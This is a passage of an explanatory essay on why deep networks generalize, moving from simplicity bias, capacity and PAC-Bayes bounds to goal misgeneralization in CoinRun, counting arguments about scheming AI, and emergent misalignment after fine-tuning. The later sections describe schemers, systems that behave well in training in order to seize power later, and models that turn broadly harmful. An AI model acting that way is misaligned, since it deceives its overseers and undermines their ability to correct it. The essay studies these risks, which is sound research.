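Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the preference for simple functions more directly. They studied functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each string of bits. There are 128 strings of seven bits, and so 2^128 such functions. If a network is trained on the right answers for 64 of the strings, 2^64 functions agree with all of those answers. Half of these functions are wrong on any given one of the other strings, so choosing among them at random would be no better than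 guessing.

Mingard and colleagues estimated how likely a network with random parameters is to compute each function. Functions with short descriptions were far more likely than functions with long ones, and this preference was strong enough to cancel the exponential growth in the number of functions as descriptions get longer. By combining the preference with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, they accurately predicted which functions networks would compute after training.

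The experimenters also altered the networks' preference for simple functions. In some networks, small differences between inputs fade from layer to layer, and in others they grow. Moving a network towards the second kind weakens the preference, and such networks predicted simple targets less well. This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the experimenters changed the preference and the predictions changed with it. But Ard Louis, a co-author, says in a commentary for the University of Oxford that the findings are too broad to explain why some network designs do better than others on specific data. The table of random-label results contains an example. The small Inception network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, beat a fully connected network with slightly more parameters by 33 percentage points, though both fitted the training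 images perfectly.

Since random parameters already favour simple functions, gradient descent may not be the main source of the preference. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues used no gradient descent and instead drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. Such a search is feasible only for small problems, but the result suggests that much of the inductive bias comes from how a network turns parameters into functions.

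Details of a network's design can change that bias. Damien Teney and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, trace the preference for simple functions to ReLU, the standard activation function. An activation function is the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output, and ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. They find that networks with ReLU are near-optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. So a preference for simplicity that helps with images does not lead to good predictions on every task.

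### Capacity, and a family with one parameter

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks have some such preference, but they deny that calling it simplicity explains why networks predict well. Their argument starts from capacity, the measure of a family's flexibility in classical learning theory. For two-way classification, capacity is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, in at least one arrangement of the points. Straight lines that divide a plane can do this with three points but never with four, so their capacity is three.

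If a family's capacity is finite, then with enough data the training error of every function in it will probably be close to its error on new data. This holds for any source, provided the old and new data are independent draws from it. If the capacity is infinite, there is no such guarantee. The theorem is about families, so a small family of only complicated functions gets the same guarantee as a small family of simple ones.

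Capacity often grows with the number of parameters, but not always. The curves y = sin(ax) have one adjustable parameter, a, and infinite capacity. Suppose we label an input positive when the curve is above zero there and negative when it is below. Setting a = 101π labels the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 positive, negative and positive, because the curve's values there are sin(10.1π), sin(1.01π) and sin(0.101π). Setting a = 1111π makes all three negative. If we write 101 as 0101, each digit of a/π except the last controls one label, so a longer number can fit any labels on a longer list of inputs of this kind.

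This family is also a counterexample to the use of k in curve fitting. In the metal bar example, the best straight line had an AIC score of 26, where lower is better. A family of sine waves with a fixed height, large enough to span the readings, can pass as close as we like to all ten for almost any choice of temperatures. Its sum of squares is then almost zero and its penalty is 2, so its score is much lower than the line's. Forster's reply that k is really a dimension doesn't help, because the family's dimension is one in any notation. Akaike's theorem doesn't cover the case, since the best value of a keeps changing as data accumulate, even with thousands of readings for a single parameter. *Inherent Complexity* (Romeijn 2016) raises the same problem, that a change of family can give an almost perfect fit with little apparent increase in complexity, and resolves it by appealing to prior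 probabilities.

### Whether any theorem covers single functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the new accounts of deep learning use "simplicity" in a different sense from classical theory. Classical theory has a theorem connecting the capacity of a family of functions to prediction. The new accounts apply the word to a property of a single function, such as smoothness or a short description. Which functions count as simple then depends on the choice of units or coding language, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting such properties to good prediction. They think calling these properties "simplicity" makes a large assumption about the data look like the application of a familiar principle.

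Belkin and colleagues give a theorem about single functions in an appendix to their paper, but it supports the philosophers' point. For data without noise, the gap between an exact fit and the true function is at most the sum of their norms times a factor that shrinks with more data. This bound is smallest for the minimum-norm solution. However, it is useful only if the true function also has a small norm, which is an assumption about nature. The bound is also very weak for images, because the factor depends on the number of images N through (N/log N)^(1/d), where d is the number of pixels. For digits with 784 pixels, going from 4,000 images to a million raises this quantity only from 1.008 to 1.014.

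Andrew Gordon Wilson makes a stronger case for simplicity in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He reproduces the puzzling behaviour with a polynomial of degree 150 whose penalty grows with each higher power. It draws a reasonable curve through structured data, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly. He argues that theorems known for decades already cover such cases. In one of them, someone gives every function a weight P before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

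error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N].

If a function's description takes b bits, we can set its weight to about 2^−b, so that functions with shorter descriptions get better guarantees. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, a function that makes no training errors and takes 4,000 bits to describe has a guaranteed error of at most about 17 per cent. Storing the parameters of the small Inception network at 32 bits each would take 53 million bits. The formula then gives an error limit of 19, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A useful guarantee therefore depends on compressing the network. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who used a refined version of the theorem to guarantee an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

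The theorem also distinguishes true labels from random ones, which neither k nor capacity can do. A function that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs at least about 166,000 bits, which puts the theorem's error bound above 1. But the theorem is much less informative when a network fits noise harmlessly. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, an exact fit must also encode the errors, which takes about 39,000 bits. The error bound is then at least 52 per cent, although the best possible predictor would disagree with only 10 per cent of equally noisy new labels.

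Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such guarantees are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to have high weights. Lotfi and colleagues say these functions have high weights because real data sets have a lot of structure, which is again an assumption about the data. The guarantee still holds, because the theorem applies to any weights fixed in advance. Someone who finds a short description that fits 50,000 images can therefore rely on the guarantee without believing that the world is simple. But the theorem doesn't explain why such a short description exists.

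Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025) look for that explanation in the images. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, they think classical theory leaves a puzzle because it assumes so little about the data. Photographs have very specific statistics, including correlations among many pixels and regularities that follow power laws across scales, and networks are good at finding and using them. The success of filters on CIFAR-10 fits this view well. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the approach a retreat from a general principle, because it means studying one domain at a time, and they doubt that the structure of images should count as simplicity. The retreat looks justified given what Teney and colleagues found about tables of data.

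### Single curves and families

Forster and Sober did not need a measure of simplicity for single curves because each of their families has one best-fitting curve. A large network can fit the data exactly with many different curves, so their account also needs a way to rank curves within the same family.

That can still be a preference among families. Because Wilson's weights sum to at most one, no more than 2^b functions can have a weight of 2^−b or higher. A function with a high weight therefore belongs to a small family fixed in advance, and the guarantee depends on that membership, however simple or contorted the function looks by itself. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about guarantees based on the size of a network's weights. A ranking of functions within one large network can thus serve the same purpose as Forster and Sober's 1994 list of polynomial families.

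Forster and Sober's 1994 argument did not have to assume that nature is simple. But explaining why networks predict the labels of photographs well does require a fact about photographs, that some function high in the network's ranking comes close to labelling them correctly.

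## Can this predict what goals a trained system learns?

High accuracy on new photographs isn't enough to predict what a network will do with inputs unlike any in its training. This matters most for agents, systems that choose a series of actions, because an agent can stay skilful in a new situation but pursue a goal other than the intended one. This is called goal misgeneralization when both goals fitted the agent's training.

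### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example, and one of the first demonstrations, comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The researchers trained a network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour brings reward, for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. In all of these levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

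The agent's score doesn't show this clearly, because an agent that runs to the end often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a rerun with the same amount of training, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed a coin, it kept moving right.

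In Forster and Sober's terms, the network defines one family of ways to play, and "reach the coin" and "go to the end" are both members of it. They fit the training levels equally well and have the same number of adjustable parameters, k, so AIC scores them equally. Their predictive accuracy is also equal, because Forster and Sober define it on new data from the same source, and every new level from that source has its coin at the end. AIC is a bad estimate of predictive accuracy in an overparameterized model, but even a perfect estimate would leave the two goals tied in CoinRun, however many levels of the same kind were added. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the same-source condition a substantial assumption, but one that is not at stake in the puzzle of why networks predict well. It does fail on levels where the coin is somewhere else, which are the levels that would show which goal the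 network learned.

Akaike's theorem doesn't establish that "the simplest goal wins", even if the two goals are put in separate families. Agents that can only run right might need fewer adjustable parameters than agents that can seek any object on the screen. With equal fit, the family that runs right would then have the better AIC score. But the penalty only estimates how much a family's success on the training levels overstates its success on further levels with the coin at the end. It gives no information about levels with the coin elsewhere. The theorem is also meant to help a person choose between families, whereas gradient descent searches within one, and nothing in the proof describes where that search ends. "The simplest goal wins" is a claim about the inductive bias of training, so the evidence for it has to come from training.

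Training levels that separate the two goals break the tie. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably in the tests, and more randomization helped further. In 100,000 training levels, 2,000 would then have misplaced coins. An agent that runs to the end and picks up about 55 per cent of them, as the baseline agent did, misses about 900. The goals therefore differ slightly in predictive accuracy, and pursuing the coin earns more reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner, and it kept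 using location as a guide until the researchers scattered the cheese over quite a large region.

Because predictive accuracy is an average, levels that separate the goals barely affect it when they are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent that nearly maximizes average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, while one that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret cannot. Regret is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent gets. If a wrong goal makes the agent do badly on one kind of level, the agent's worst-case regret is high, however rare that kind is. In grid-world tests, training methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theorem describes. The designer still has to include levels that separate the goals in the set of possible levels.

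Even "go to the end" could mean either moving right or moving to the wall. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent passed through it and kept going. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. A single training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin in the same system.

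### From double descent to goals

In December 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger drew conclusions about goals from double descent in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*. Like Belkin and colleagues, he explained the second descent by an inductive bias that selects a good solution from the many that fit the training data exactly. He took this as strong evidence that training favours functions that are simple to describe and quick to compute.

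He thought such a bias would also encourage two dangerous outcomes. A network might run its own internal search for actions that serve some objective, because a search procedure is a compact way to produce good behaviour in many situations. It might also do well in training by pursuing a simpler stand-in for the intended goal, which he called pseudo-alignment. His follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), argues that the bias will still matter as data and models grow. He argued that all the improvement beyond the threshold comes from the bias, so a larger network can be simpler than a smaller one if simplicity isn't measured by the number of parameters. He didn't think the larger network's full description would be shorter, because its weights contain a lot of noise, but he suspected that its description would be shorter if one could count only the essential part.

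Double descent shows that inductive bias matters once many functions fit the training data exactly. But the experiments measure error on new data from the same source, so they can't show which of two goals the bias favours when both have the same error on that source.

A commenter on the follow-up post also objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. A penalty on large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, and rounding the weights does the reverse. Hubinger's argument about internal search relies on "simple" meaning short to describe, while much of the evidence from double descent concerns smoothness. The later experiments by Mingard and colleagues found a preference for short descriptions, though for functions of only a few bits.

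Another commenter pointed out that a search repeats the same steps many times, but a plain network uses each weight once per input and would have to store every repetition separately. This objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, because they reuse the same weights for each new word.

### Counting goals

Counting arguments try to predict goals without measuring the bias. In the general form given by *Counting arguments in AI safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith have both argued this way about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith notes that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a very wide range of long-term goals could give a schemer a reason to behave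 well in training. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore fit the training. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which he claims only that training could produce a schemer in many ways and that the possibility deserves substantive weight.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right. One chosen at random would solve about one new problem in 20,000, yet trained networks do learn to add. Networks can also learn the bad functions, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training networks to fit their training data and fail on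 other data. These networks scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50, although their parameters were close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 per cent.

This defeats any argument that counts functions and treats them as equally likely. A defender can instead weight each function by how likely training is to reach it. Suppose training reaches a single desired goal with probability 1/256, and there are 1,000 undesired goals. If training reaches each undesired goal with probability one in a million, the desired goal is about four times as likely as all the others together. If that probability is one in 30,000, the undesired goals are together more than eight times as likely as the desired one. The count is 1,000 in both cases, so the count alone can't determine whether training is more likely to reach the desired goal or an undesired one.

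Hubinger has answered that we should count algorithms, not functions. If we fill an endless tape with random bits and run whatever program it begins with, the probability of getting a particular program of b bits is 2^−b. A program that stores the 992 answers separately needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone, far more than a program that adds, so this way of counting doesn't predict overfitting. It leaves open whether schemers have shorter programs than non-schemers, and whether gradient descent finds programs with anything like these probabilities.

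New data from the same source as the training data expose an overfitted network, but they don't expose an agent that has learned to run to the end of the level, or a schemer that behaves well throughout training. The success of deep learning is therefore strong evidence about which function training selects when the candidates differ on data from that source, but much weaker evidence when they agree on it. Belrose and Pope do cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that training performance is an excellent predictor of test performance even when the test data look fairly different. CoinRun is an exception, since moving the coin was enough to break that relationship. Carlsmith answers that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before the evidence came in, and that people remain ignorant of how training selects goals.

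Belrose and Pope also deny that a system has a "true" goal to be counted, since they see a goal as just a way of describing behaviour. The mismatch between CoinRun's agent and its critic gives this view some support. But even if they are right, the problem of predicting the behaviour remains, and they accept that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

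Both sides of this dispute appeal to simplicity, but in different senses. Carlsmith discusses the argument that training might favour schemers because they can have very simple goals, meaning goals with short descriptions. Belrose and Pope answer that networks tend to learn smooth functions, whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

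A simplicity measure can predict which goal a system learns only if we fix the measure before seeing the result. Otherwise, we can choose one that makes whatever goal the system learned count as simple. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that every assignment of probabilities corresponds to a code in which more likely things get shorter descriptions. Suppose seven of eight training runs produced agents that run right and one produced an agent that seeks the coin. We could give "run right" a one-bit code and "seek the coin" a three-bit code, then claim that training favored the simpler goal. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a similar point about predictors in general and concludes that identifying a network's particular bias can only be a starting point for explaining its success.

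### Broad and narrow solutions in language models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They named this emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment*, describe the same effect from fine-tuning on risky financial advice, extreme sports recommendations and bad medical advice. As in CoinRun, the training data fit more than one disposition. A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money or about everything, and only its answers to questions on other subjects would show which it had learned.

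*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that the broad solution is much easier to achieve than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This is evidence of a bias towards the broad solution. But researchers already knew that models generalized broadly when Soligo and colleagues made the comparison, so the comparison explains a known result instead of predicting a new one.

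*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also describes a search for a narrower solution, using 29 schedules for varying the size of the training steps. The researchers fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice and looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions. They found no meaningful case, and the largest gap in behaviour shrank as they added questions. Across their experiments, models with lower loss on the narrow data were usually more misaligned elsewhere. Training loss is easy to choose as a measure in advance, but here it tracked how far a model had moved towards the broad solution and didn't identify a narrow one. All 29 schedules may have led to the same solution.

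The model's state before fine-tuning was more informative. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used its internal activity on each question at that stage to predict between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning. They had to fit the relation to some of those scores first, then tested it on held-out questions.

The effect may be less stable than early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of the recovery to differences in response length. After they equalized the lengths, further training could again push models into misalignment and back out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and says the broad generalization is still unexplained.

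### Measures fixed in advance

Description length has had a more direct test, though with image classifiers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network trained on N examples behaves as if it selected the rule with the lowest

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example,

where the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts labels than the true probabilities would. This resembles AIC with description length in place of k. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.3 extra bits per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.1. The shortcut wins up to 4,500 examples and the better rule wins after that. If two rules predict equally well on the training source, as the CoinRun goals do, the shorter one wins however large N becomes. So "the simplest goal wins" does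 follow from this hypothesis, but the hypothesis is about how networks learn and has to be tested on them.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory with handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low and high. The colour of each digit was an easy but unreliable clue, and a watermark was a more complex one. With more data, the networks switched between features in the order that the theory predicted from description lengths. This is a real prediction, since the theory specifies those lengths without reference to which feature a network ends up using. But the length of a rule's description depends on the learning method, so the measure partly reflects what that method already learns easily.

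The measure closest to k is the local learning coefficient, from Watanabe's theory of singular families. It describes how quickly the volume of parameter settings near a solution shrinks as we require their performance to be closer to that solution's. In a regular family it equals k/2, but in a singular one it is often smaller. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that simplicity in this theory means a smaller coefficient, not fewer parameters. Unlike k, the coefficient can differ between solutions within one network.

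Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents. For an idealized Bayesian learner, a simpler policy wins over one with less regret until the number of episodes n satisfies approximately

n / log n = difference in coefficients / difference in regret.

They predicted that real agents would move in sudden steps from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones. To test this, they trained agents to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40 per cent of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Early in training, the agents moved up or left at random. They then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The average coefficient over 25 runs rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across these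 stages.

Elliott and colleagues chose the measure before these experiments, and the results agreed with it. But it predicted only the order in which policies appear when the training levels separate the goals. If the cheese is always in the corner, the two goals have equal regret, and the theory favours whichever has the lower coefficient. The values 126 and 329 don't settle which goal that is, because regret then no longer depends on what the agent does when the cheese is elsewhere. The coefficient also drifted down late in training while the policy barely changed, so it measures how a network encodes a policy rather than how simple the goal is to state. The theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, and its relation to gradient descent is still unproved.

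Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the bias from the behaviour of trained agents rather than from a general measure of simplicity. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and features of the first object kept some of their value after training on the second.

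Brown and Young's predictor assigns each feature a salience, which determines how fast training raises the feature's value to the agent. Suppose the value of shape rises four times as fast as the value of colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross will then value a black cross four-fifths as much as the red one, and a red ring one-fifth as much. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the agents' choices, so they fixed the measure only after seeing some results. But when they fitted the predictor only to agents trained on a single object, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two.

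Forster and Sober's account applies much better to this predictor than to the agents. The predictor has 57 parameters to fit to more than 80,000 recorded choice frequencies, while each agent has 4.8 million parameters. The predictor's forecasts should hold for more agents of the same kind, but the saliences may not carry over to other kinds. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so colour outweighed shape. Both studies used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, so knowing the type of network isn't enough to tell which feature an agent will follow.
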